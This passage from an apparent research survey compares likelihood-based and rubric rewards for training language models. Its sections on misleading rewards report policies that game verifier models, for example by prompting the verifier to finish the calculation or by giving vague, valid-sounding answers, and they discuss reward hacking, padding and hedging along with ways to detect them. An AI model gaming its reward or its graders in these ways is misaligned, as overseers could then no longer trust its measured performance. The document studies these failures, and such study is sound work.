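In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues published a comparison that avoids most of these problems. They ran seven training methods in one set-up: SFT, an ordinary 0/1 reward, the product of token probabilities (VeriFree), the mean of those probabilities, the logarithm of the product, that logarithm divided by answer length, and JEPO. They trained two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers, and the other two datasets have long answers.

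The study tests a version of the mean that is simpler than RLPR. This version lacks RLPR's no-reasoning baseline and filter, and its update includes the answer term, which RLPR leaves out. The study does not test NOVER.

The table gives accuracy on the short-answer datasets with groups of 32 traces. The first number in each cell is for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The second is for sampling at temperature 1, in which each token is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. JEPO is missing because the team ran it only with groups of four.

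| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reward | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Product | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Logarithm | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Logarithm per token | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |
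| SFT, no trace | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |

Under greedy decoding, every likelihood reward does about as well as the 0/1 reward or slightly better, though the 0/1 reward was at a disadvantage because it accepted only exact matches. Under sampling, the product reward stays close to the 0/1 reward, while the two logarithmic rewards fall 7 to 13 points behind.

The likely cause is how each reward treats mistakes. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the product falls by less than 0.01, but the logarithm falls by 4.6. A policy trained on logarithms therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, greedy decoding gets every question right, but sampling gets 60% right.

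The same caution leads to much lower perplexity with the logarithmic rewards. For Llama on MATH, the perplexity of the reference answers was 2.2 after training with the logarithmic reward, 7.1 with the product reward and 13.9 with the 0/1 reward.

### Probability or log-probability

Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain probability, partly because log-probability methods had done worse than verifiers in results from Tang and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' own tables contain no log-probability run. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that the logarithm looked weak in the earlier results because the evaluation used sampling at temperature 1, and their own table fits that explanation.

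JEPO, which averages over traces before taking the logarithm, did better in Tang and colleagues' experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on MATH, and compared JEPO with training on rewards from a verifier that recognises equivalent expressions. At 8 billion parameters, the verifier-trained model scored higher on the training questions, but the two models were about equal on the test set. At 70 billion, the JEPO-trained model scored about 70% on the test set, modestly higher than the verifier-trained model.

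Tang and colleagues also used a set of 22,000 harder problems, at least 40% of which have answers that the verifier cannot check, such as an inequality that must hold for all real x. When an LLM judge rechecked the answers that the verifier had rejected, JEPO scored slightly higher than the verifier-trained policy, mostly because of the uncheckable problems. A hybrid that used the verifier for problems where at least one response passed, and JEPO for the rest, scored well both with and without the judge.

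Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no strong difference between JEPO and the plain logarithm under greedy decoding and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity was not worthwhile. In their sampled results, however, JEPO in groups of four beat the plain logarithm by 3.5 to 6.2 points in all four combinations of model and dataset, though it still trailed the product.

The dispute also concerns the answer term, which Zhou and colleagues think should count for little after a bad trace. Tang and colleagues give this term a low weight on short answers, which fits that view. They suspect that larger weights encourage the policy to memorise answers regardless of the trace. However, greedy scores with the plain logarithm show little harm.

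For short answers, the choice between the product and the logarithm depends mainly on how people will use the policy. The product is safer if they will sample from it, and the logarithm is better if they need its probabilities to be informative. For long answers, only the logarithm is workable because the product shrinks to almost zero, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends log-probabilities in this case.

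### Long answers and vanishing traces

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions with mostly long responses. No program can check these answers, so they measured how well each policy predicted reference answers it had not trained on. The table gives the perplexity on these answers, with the average trace length in tokens in brackets. Lengths include formatting, and the five tokens in the SFT row are all formatting.

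| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| Product | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mean | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Logarithm | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| Logarithm per token | 3.06 (9) | 2.78 (9) | 2.57 (14) | 2.44 (14) |
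| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
| SFT, no trace | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |

On proofs, the policies learned nothing from the product reward. On Alpaca, it helped Qwen a little and made Llama worse. Policies trained with any of the other rewards reached almost exactly the same perplexity as SFT, but they did so by dropping their reasoning. Their traces shrank from hundreds of tokens to about ten, which leaves room for a few words at most. They had learned to answer directly, which SFT would have taught them with far less compute.

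The few words left in the traces before proofs made no difference either. If some traces helped more than others, averaging the probability of the reference over many traces before taking the logarithm would give a higher value, by Jensen's inequality, which JEPO is based on. For the Llama policy trained on the logarithm, averaging over 32 traces raised the log-probability per token from −0.79 to −0.68 on MATH, but left it at −1.1124 on proofs. Even for the product-trained policy, which still wrote 470 tokens before each proof, the increase on proofs was less than 0.001.

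*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a similar loss in ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning models trained on answers without reasoning traces quickly stop writing complete traces, and accuracy scores mostly don't show this change.

### Why the traces shrink

Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain the decline, but they found what starts it. Before training, they sampled 1,000 traces from the Llama model for each of 100 problems. On the same problem, longer traces tended to make the reference less probable. The advantage compares traces for the same problem, so training favours the shorter ones from the first step. On MATH, they did not find this correlation when they used the probability instead of its logarithm, presumably because most probabilities were too close to zero to differ visibly.

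The model also predicted the reference better directly after the question than after its own reasoning trace, perhaps because it had little exposure to text with its own reasoning between a question and an answer of this kind. Under the logarithmic rewards, the traces also shorten at first on mathematics problems with short answers, but they lengthen again once the policy learns to use them, whereas the traces for long answers never lengthen again.

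One possible reason is that useful long traces take longer to learn. The reward arrives once per trace, and the more tokens a trace has, the harder it is to tell which of them helped. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which a solution needs n steps that each succeed with probability p. The signal-to-noise ratio of a reward for the final answer is then proportional to p^(n/2), so if p is one half, going from 10 steps to 20 divides the ratio by 32.

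Their remedy uses a reference solution without computing its likelihood. A language model extracts the intermediate results from the solution, and each segment of the trace earns a reward for the new results it reaches. This led to progress on very hard mathematics problems where rewarding the final answer led to none, but those problems had checkable answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues doubt that slow learning fully explains their own result. Slow learning doesn't explain why the product causes no initial decline on short answers, and if long traces only needed time, forcing the policy to keep them should have helped, but it didn't.

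Another possibility is that the model can reason within its layers while it processes a long answer, and needs a written trace only when the answer is too short for that. The scoring method may add to this effect, because the model predicts each token of a proof given all the correct tokens before it. By the middle of the proof, its input already includes half of the argument. A trace can help with the opening and the choice of method, but most of the tokens come later.

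### Attempts to keep the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second subtracted reward for every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length, set at between 100 and 500 tokens. Both kept the traces longer but made the reference answers less probable, and stronger penalties reduced the probability further.

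The third was a warm start. They generated traces with the original model and fine-tuned it to write the reference after them, computing the loss only on the answer tokens. This trained the model to answer after a trace without training it on what the trace should contain. When they applied the likelihood rewards, the traces settled at 100 to 200 tokens, and perplexity again only matched that of SFT.

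### Two results that point the other way

Tang and colleagues had earlier found that reasoning does help on long proofs. They trained Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source. At each size, the model trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than the one trained with SFT, both after the same number of passes through the data and at the end of training.

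Part of this gain came from direct training on the reference. When the weight of the answer term was reduced to 0.01, the 70-billion-parameter model learned much more slowly, and without the term it levelled off at a worse score. The JEPO paper suggests that the trace for a proof is only an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the proof itself. JEPO also trains the model on each proof after many different traces, and this variety could reduce overfitting even if the traces contained little useful reasoning.

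Tang and colleagues trained at a much larger scale. They used 128 questions per update for the smaller model and 64 for the larger, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 8. Tang and colleagues also trained about ten times as long, with a learning rate 25 times lower. Kwiatkowski and colleagues accept that JEPO may beat SFT with that much more computation. Tang and colleagues compared the methods after equal amounts of data, which gave JEPO more computation because it must also generate four traces per question. In the warm-start experiment, Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave SFT as much computation as reinforcement learning.

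*NOVER* reports larger gains, on different tasks. It trains Qwen2.5 models on seven datasets of reasoning questions, stories, social situations and translation, usually with about 2,000 examples each. It excludes reasoning questions whose reference is only a number, a word or a single sentence. Multiple-choice questions are scored by matching the answer, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judges the open-ended ones.

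| Training | 3 billion parameters, average | 7 billion parameters, average | 7 billion, Natural Reasoning | 7 billion, General Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 48.5 |
| None, with a prompt to reason | 27.6 | 34.6 | 31.2 | 57.6 |
| SFT | 30.5 | 38.9 | 27.5 | 45.2 |
| NOVER | 39.4 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 61.8 |

NOVER beat SFT on all seven datasets at both model sizes, but SFT was sometimes a weak baseline. On two of the general reasoning sets, Natural Reasoning and General Thoughts, SFT left the 7-billion-parameter model worse than before training. On General Thoughts, NOVER beat SFT by 16.6 points, but the untrained model would have beaten SFT by 12.4 points if simply prompted to reason.

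With the larger model, SFT beat NOVER by 29.7 to 23.4 on FANToM, a test of what characters in a conversation know. Some of its questions have false premises, such as asking what a character thinks of a film that the others discussed while that character was away. SFT can learn to refuse these questions from the training answers. NOVER can only reinforce responses the policy already generates, and these hardly ever included refusals.

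The paper also reports an advantage over verifiers, again from its own runs. On web questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.6 with NOVER, 33.5 with SFT and 30.0 with the *General-Reasoner* verifier. With Gemini as the verifier, it scored 21.6 under a strict prompt and 3.8 under a lenient one. The *General-Reasoner* verifier had almost matched VeriFree in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where every reference was a few tokens long. Longer references may explain why it did poorly here.

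### What could explain the disagreement

NOVER has no term that trains directly on the reference answer, so it cannot turn into SFT as the other methods can. Its traces still collapsed in early versions, sometimes to a single keyword naming the subject of the question, which suggests that direct training on the reference is not the only cause of collapse. In other runs, the traces grew into long, garbled text. Updating the scoring model along with the policy, adding the efficiency reward and giving badly formatted responses no reward eventually stabilized training.

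| | Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | *NOVER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 3 billion | 8 and 70 billion | 3 and 7 billion |
| Tasks without short answers | Proofs, everyday instructions | Proofs | Explanations, stories, translation |
| Trains directly on the reference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure | Likelihood of the reference | Likelihood of the reference | Correctness, with a judge for open-ended answers |
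| Result against SFT | Equal | Better | Better on seven datasets, worse on FANToM |

The choice of measure is probably the main reason for the conflict with *NOVER*. SFT trains directly for the likelihood of the reference, so it is hard to beat on that measure, but a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee better answers. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results on MATH, SFT lowered Llama's perplexity from 67 to 2.6, while greedy accuracy fell from 17.1% to 14.4%. With the 0/1 reward, perplexity ended at 13.9 and accuracy rose to 42.7%.

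A policy that equals SFT in perplexity on proofs could therefore write better proofs than SFT, or equally poor ones. The remedies that preserved the traces may also be worth re-evaluating, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues judged them by likelihood too. NOVER's penalty for moving away from the starting model is 100 times as strong as the one in their mathematics runs, yet NOVER still improved on graded answers.

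Tang and colleagues also measured likelihood, so differences in measurement cannot explain the conflict with their results. The longer training, bigger batches and larger models are more likely causes, but no experiment has yet varied them one at a time. Tang and colleagues didn't grade any sampled proofs because they considered long answers hard to assess even for frontier models. Kwiatkowski and colleagues reported only likelihoods and trace lengths for long answers, so neither study shows whether the policies that kept their reasoning wrote better proofs.

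## How likelihood rewards mislead training

A likelihood reward increases when the policy's reasoning trace makes a fixed reference answer more probable, so there is no judge for the policy to persuade. The policy writes the trace without seeing the reference, and most of these methods ignore the policy's own answer when computing the reward. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted a lone "{" as correct. That output would gain nothing under a likelihood reward because it doesn't help a model predict the reference.

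*NOVER* explains why its runs with a model as verifier did so poorly on web questions. Under the lenient Gemini prompt, the policy learned to give rough, valid-sounding ideas instead of precise answers, and the 7-billion-parameter model ended far below its starting score of 20.7%. A stricter prompt gave so few rewards that the 3-billion-parameter model failed to train. With the *General-Reasoner* verifier, the policy sometimes wrote the first steps of a solution and prompted the verifier to finish the calculation, and the verifier then solved the problem itself and passed the response. The 3-billion-parameter model ended at 18.3% with this verifier, about where it had started, and at 28.1% with NOVER's likelihood reward.

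This protection is limited because only the reference stays fixed during training. The traces change, and so does the scoring model in most of these methods. *NOVER* argues that a policy which scores itself is not "both athlete and referee", since the reference is objective. That is a fair defence of any single score. Over a whole run, however, the reward rises whenever the reference becomes more probable, whether because the reasoning has improved, the traces have started to sound like the reference, or the policy has memorized it.

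### Correct answers in other words

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* gives the example of a question about whether quantum physics is deterministic, with the reference answer "No". The answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic" is just as correct, but as with 8/5 and 1.6, a perfect trace earns less reward if the policy would word the answer differently from the reference.

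Much of this loss cancels out, because the advantage compares traces scored against the same reference. The reward still favors traces that lead into the reference's wording, such as "so the answer is no". This does little harm when both arguments are sound, but a bad argument that leads into that wording can also score higher than a good one that doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the wording of reference answers matters in mathematics by adding equivalent answers to the references. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a rule verifier, sampled its answers to the MATH-12k problems and kept those the verifier accepted. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with VeriFree on these extended sets did only slightly better on four mathematics benchmarks than one trained on the original references. Zhou and colleagues call the dependence on wording a minor limitation of their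 method, which seems right for mathematics, where most answers have only a few common forms. We can infer little about prose from this result, because a sentence has far more equivalents than a mathematical answer.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) applies a similar idea to multi-turn agents. It groups attempts whose outcomes mean the same thing and scores a small set of reference answers from the group, so the reward depends less on any one wording.

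Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) keeps the single reference but also takes the policy's own answer y into account. For a group of traces z₁ to z_G and reference a, it computes a weighted average:

CER reward of y = sum of [π(y | x, zⱼ) × π(a | x, zⱼ)] / sum of π(y | x, zⱼ)

An answer scores well if the reasoning traces that make it likely also make the reference likely. This rewards correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, but it can also reward wrong ones. One training question asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer, 14, earned 0.752, while 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing. The paper says 13 earned partial credit because it is close to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. The answer 13 earned credit because the same traces made both numbers likely.

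The paper also proves that the average CER reward equals the rate of exact matches. CER therefore redistributes credit without adding any, and a policy that never writes "No" still receives no reward. Even so, when the training data were general questions, CER had the best average score of all the single rewards in the paper's comparison, including VeriFree.

### Style and wrong references

In long references, most tokens are ordinary words, and their combined effect on the reward can outweigh that of the few tokens that matter. Suppose a 200-token reference advises a patient not to take ibuprofen. A trace that reaches the opposite conclusion can earn a higher reward than one that reaches the right conclusion. This can happen when the wrong trace is closer in style to the reference and so makes all the other tokens slightly more probable.

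| Trace | Probability of "not" | Probability of each other token | Mean reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.8005 | −44.5 |
| Wrong conclusion, closer style | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.8065 | −44.2 |

The dangerous trace gets the highest score under both rewards because of how they combine token probabilities. The probabilities themselves can be informative. In an example from RLPR, a response puts two options in the wrong order, and the probability drops at exactly that place in the reference. A formula can obscure this drop by adding it to the values for hundreds of other tokens.

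The cholesterol example from *NOVER* may show the effect of wording. The trace with the lower perplexity gives the better account of fibre, but it also claims that the small intestine turns cholesterol into bile acids. The liver does this, as the lower-ranked trace correctly states. The favoured trace ends by calling the "gastrohepatic cycle" the primary mechanism for eliminating cholesterol, in almost the same words that open the reference. *NOVER* did not test whether that sentence caused the lower perplexity, but it probably contributed.

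The same example has a poor reference. The circulation of bile between gut and liver is usually called the enterohepatic circulation, so a trace that used the standard term would probably have scored worse. If a reference is wrong, the reward favours reasoning that leads to the error. A verifier has the same weakness, but VeriFree and the logarithmic methods also train the policy to write the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to remove noisy examples from their data. For RLPR, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to select questions by difficulty, a filter that doesn't catch wrong references.

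### How well the reward ranks responses

RLPR's favourable comparison with human labels, reported in the previous section, comes from a small study. Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from a publicly released model, and human annotators marked each one correct or incorrect. The team kept only questions that had both correct and incorrect responses, and included 50 mathematical questions alongside the general ones.

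On mathematics, the rules scored 95% and the trained verifier scored 92%, while the likelihood reward beat the verifier by at least 2%. Even a scoring model with 0.5 billion parameters beat the trained verifier on both sets. Larger scoring models helped on general questions but barely helped on mathematics.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the reward was correlated with response length. The correlation averaged −0.06 and was statistically significant for only 8% of questions. But with eight responses per question, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant, so the test would miss a moderate length bias on any one question.

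These are good results for reliability on this kind of question, but they don't measure exploitability, because the responses came from a model that had not been trained against this reward.

### Guessing and memorising

When a question has few possible answers, a policy can earn reward without reasoning. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* with 0/1 rewards on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Training accuracy climbed while test accuracy stalled, and some responses chose the right option after reasoning that did not support it.

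Likelihood rewards remove part of this problem. Suppose eight traces on a five-option question are all useless. A verifier will sometimes accept a lucky guess, giving the trace before it a large positive advantage. With a likelihood reward, each trace gets about 0.2, so the advantages are close to zero. But the policy can still learn which answers are common. If option B is correct in 30% of the training questions, favoring B gets a higher average reward than guessing evenly. RLPR's correction helps because a trace gets no reward unless it beats the score without a trace.

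Methods with an answer term risk memorisation. Over repeated passes through the data, the policy could learn to produce each reference after any trace. The rewards within a group would then be nearly equal, and the policy would stop learning to reason on those questions. VeriFree's answer term starts weak on hard questions, but its weight grows with the probability of the reference.

Tang and colleagues suspected such memorisation, but no experiment has clearly shown it with likelihood rewards. The models in VeriFree's published runs had little opportunity to memorise answers, because 3,000 to 4,000 steps of 16 questions is roughly one pass through the 61,000 questions. *NOVER* mentions stable training for over 200,000 steps, which must be dozens of passes through its small datasets, but NOVER has no answer term. The paper also judged stability by the length and diversity of responses, which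 would not reveal memorised answers.

The answer term can also train the model to give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning, as in Zhou and colleagues' seven-apples example. Each update that makes "6" more likely after reasoning that leads to 7 also raises the reward for that flawed trace the next time. This is still a hypothesis, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues' greedy-decoding scores give it little support.

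### Hedging

Suppose a policy has narrowed a problem down to two answers. It can write a trace that leaves both open, which gives the reference a probability of 0.5. Or it can commit to one of them, which gives the reference 0.99 if the choice is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. If it chooses correctly half the time, the average rewards are:

| Trace | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
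| Leaves both answers open | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Commits to one | 0.50 | −2.31 |

The probability reward is equal for the two strategies, but the logarithm strongly favours hedging. In a group with two right commitments, two wrong ones and one hedge, the hedge gets an advantage of 1.61 under the logarithm and 0 under the plain probability. Under the logarithm, committing at this level of confidence gives a higher expected reward than hedging only if the policy is right at least 85% of the time. JEPO gives the hedge no advantage in this example, because leaving it out doesn't change the group's average probability.

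Hedging is not always a fault, because a policy that doesn't know the answer should spread its probability. In the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, hedging in the answer probabilities improved perplexity but made sampled answers less accurate. So far, the formula is the only reason to think that policies also learn to write indecisive traces. Whether they do matters for current work, because newer methods such as *GeneralThinker* (2026) still use the log-probability of the whole reference as a reward.

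### Padding and the "curse of proxy"

The length factor in NOVER's reasoning perplexity is meant to correct a bias, but it also makes padding profitable:

| Trace | Tokens | Ordinary perplexity | NOVER's reasoning perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 100 | 3.0 | 1.217 |
| Padded, equally useful | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.149 |
| Padded, less useful | 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.192 |

Both padded traces beat the concise one. The margins are small, but NOVER rewards only the rank, so any margin is enough.

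The efficiency reward doesn't help in this case because it requires a trace to be both shorter and lower in perplexity than another. Padding makes a trace longer but lowers its perplexity below that of the concise trace, so neither meets both conditions. To beat the equally useful padded trace on both, the concise one would need an ordinary perplexity below about 2.2. The maximum response length does limit padding, since a response cut off before its closing tag breaks the format and earns nothing.

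*NOVER* doesn't test padding separately, but it attributes the garbled and collapsed traces of its early versions to what it calls the "curse of proxy", the tendency of an imprecise reward to invite reward hacking. Its experiments removed parts of the method and tracked the length of the responses:

- With only the format and rank rewards, both failures occurred.
- Updating the scoring model helped a lot, though the text still occasionally exploded in the end.
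- The efficiency reward and the strict format rule let training recover from these episodes, but they kept coming back.
- Only the full method trained stably.

The paper attributes the explosions to a growing mismatch between the policy and the model that scores it. Updating the scoring model helped, which supports this explanation. Padding may also have contributed, because the reward included the length factor throughout. A run without that factor would show whether it did. Response length is also a crude measure, since a policy can exploit a reward with responses of normal length.

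### Traces that don't affect the answer

Even a trace of normal length may have no influence on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this in policies trained with 0/1 rewards. The researchers cut each trace off after every token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full trace. If the two probabilities are the same from the start, the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began, and the trace has a causal importance of zero.

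When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 40 reasoning tasks, causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency, which measures whether another model can work out the answer from the trace without seeing the question, fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

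Likelihood rewards can have this problem too, because they measure how probable the reference is after the trace, even if the trace contributed nothing to that probability. If the policy can already answer from the question alone, the reference might have a probability of 0.95 after any trace. All the traces then get the same reward, which no longer keeps the reasoning connected to the answer. RLPR's correction cuts their reward to zero, but a group of zeros doesn't improve the reasoning either. The closest evidence from likelihood rewards is that traces shrink when answers are long.

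Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two remedies for their 0/1 rewards. One was fine-tuning the model on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning. The other was adding the two measures to the reward, which improved the traces without reducing accuracy. Nobody has yet reported the same test with a likelihood reward.

### Signs in the training logs

The reward curve alone can't reveal these failures, because most of them raise the reward. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the probability of the reference answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro during a VeriFree run, and suggested using the probability to measure reasoning ability. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this is weak evidence that the probability would reveal a failing run.

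More useful checks need a few extra measurements. VeriFree can stop sampling where the answer begins, so the trainer has to sample some answers just for monitoring. Scoring the reference answer without a reasoning trace, or with only half of one, takes just one more forward pass.

| Failure | Evidence | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward for correct answers in other words | Observed in mathematics, with a small effect | An independent grader accepts answers on questions where the reward stays low |
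| Style outweighs content | Follows from the formula | Common words become more probable, but the decisive ones do not |
| Wrong reference | Follows from the formula | Most sampled answers agree with each other but not with the reference |
| Guessing | Observed with 0/1 rewards | Training reward rises while test accuracy stalls |
| Memorised references | Suspected, and follows from the answer term | The score without a trace catches up with the score with one, but only on training questions |
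| Answer contradicts the trace | Follows from the answer term | Sampled answers differ from the conclusion of the trace |
| Hedging | Observed in answer probabilities, not in traces | Sampled answers are much less accurate than the most probable ones |
| Padding | Follows from NOVER's formula | Traces grow while the ordinary perplexity of the reference stays flat |
| Garbled or vanishing traces | Observed in early versions of NOVER | Length changes sharply, or the format reward falls |
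| Traces that don't affect the answer | Observed with 0/1 rewards | Cutting the trace short barely changes the probability of the answer |

Reading the traces is a poor substitute for these measurements. Wang and colleagues asked a 72-billion-parameter model to spot the AR-LSAT responses that reached the right option by faulty reasoning. It scored about 40 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. A method based on cutting traces short scored about 60, and their own method scored about 80. Their method computes the gradient that each trace would produce in the model, sorts these gradients into two clusters, and has a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the hacking.

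## Writing the criteria: rubrics and generated checklists

Under a likelihood reward, a decisive word in a long reference answer, such as the "not" in "do not take ibuprofen", can have very little effect on the reward. A rubric writer can make the same advice worth five points out of eighteen. But someone has to write such criteria for thousands of questions, and the policy earns nothing for qualities the writer left out.

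### Experts

Much of the research on rubric rewards relies on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. Some criteria carry negative weights for harmful content, so a model can score below zero. One open research agent scored −13.0 in tests by Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) in *DR Tulu*. HealthBench began as a test, but Gunjal and colleagues trained on most of its conversations and kept 1,000 for evaluation.

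Few projects have this much expert time available. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), people wrote rubrics for 1,500 everyday training prompts and 1,864 in science and mathematics. The technical prompts needed 18 criteria each. At that rate, the 61,000 questions used to train VeriFree would require over a million criteria.

Experts have much less work to do when every prompt poses the same task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, train a model to rewrite search queries at the investment firm Vanguard. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria that apply to every query, such as whether the rewrite keeps the names and dates in the question. A single set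 of criteria wouldn't work for medical advice, where each question needs different facts. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for every prompt, covering correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness, the policy did worse than with criteria written for each prompt.

### A good and a bad set of criteria

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. Here are two invented rubrics for this prompt, each worth 18 points:

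| Bad criteria | Points | Good criteria | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the risks of ibuprofen | 5 | Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 |
| Mentions bleeding | 5 | States that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 |
| Addresses the safety of combining the two drugs | 5 | Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | 3 |
| Suggests paracetamol, names a sign of internal bleeding and recommends asking a pharmacist | 3 | Names a sign of internal bleeding, such as black stools | 3 |
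| | | Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 |

A safe response tells the patient not to combine ibuprofen with warfarin because of the risk of serious bleeding, suggests paracetamol, and recommends asking a pharmacist if that doesn't help. A dangerous response says that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, but that the risk of bleeding with warfarin is a myth and the combination is safe. Both responses get 15 points under the bad criteria. Under the good criteria, the safe response still gets 15 and the dangerous one gets 0.

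The dangerous response scores well on the bad criteria because they only require it to cover a topic, and it mentions bleeding even though it denies the risk. The good criteria state the correct claim, so the judge only has to check whether the response makes it. Shao and colleagues call these criteria assertive and the vaguer ones descriptive. When a language model wrote criteria for research questions from memory, only 22% were assertive.

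Stating the claim in the criterion also means the judge needs to know less. In their prompt for generating rubrics, Rezaei and colleagues advise against criteria such as "Names a 2010 Nobel Prize winner" and recommend listing the acceptable names instead. But a rubric covers only the facts it lists, so the safe response would lose no points under either rubric if it added a wrong dose of paracetamol.

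Overlapping criteria distort the weights. The first three bad criteria reward much the same content, so that content accounts for 15 of the 18 points. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) name overlap as one of the main problems in writing rubrics, along with omitted requirements and descriptions so vague that the score depends on the judge's interpretation.

The last bad criterion is a compound item with three parts. The safe response meets two of them but gets no points, because judges usually require every part, as Rezaei and colleagues instruct theirs to do. The good rubric splits the item into three, worth eight points in total, and the response gets five points. Splitting also helps reinforcement learning, because the reward rises when the policy improves on just one part.

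### Working from a reference answer

A strong language model can write criteria far more cheaply than a physician, and a reference answer gives it facts to put in them. Gunjal and colleagues generated rubrics this way for about 40,000 prompts, half in medicine and half in science. They set four requirements:

- The criteria should rest on expert knowledge, either directly or through a good reference answer.
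- Together they should cover several aspects of quality, including common mistakes.
- Their weights should reflect their importance.
- A judge should be able to assess each criterion by itself, without outside information.

The model reads the question and the reference, and is told that the reference may not be exhaustive. It then writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a category and a weight. Essential criteria get 5 points, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2, and pitfalls −1 or −2. For training, the team replaced these weights with one fixed weight per category. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

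When a reference answer contains little detail, the model writing the rubric has to find criteria elsewhere. One science question asks how well boric acid dissolves in ethanol and benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is only that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, so most must come from the question or the model's own knowledge. One criterion gives four points for explaining what immulcifiers do.

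Pitfall criteria are hard to word. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase them positively, as mistakes to avoid, so that a response earns credit for meeting them. But they prompt the model to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In one published example, about treating severe acidosis, a response meets the pitfall criterion by leaving out the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast. The original weight of −1 penalizes this omission, but pitfalls carry a positive weight in training, so a judge that took the wording literally would reward it.

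Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2. They suggest this is because models are poor at anticipating mistakes. Confused wording may be another reason.

They also compared authors by training the same policy on rubrics from different sources and testing it on the 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations:

| Author of the rubrics | HealthBench score |
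|---|---|
| Physicians | 34.8 |
| o3-mini, with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| o3-mini, without a reference answer | 32.0 |

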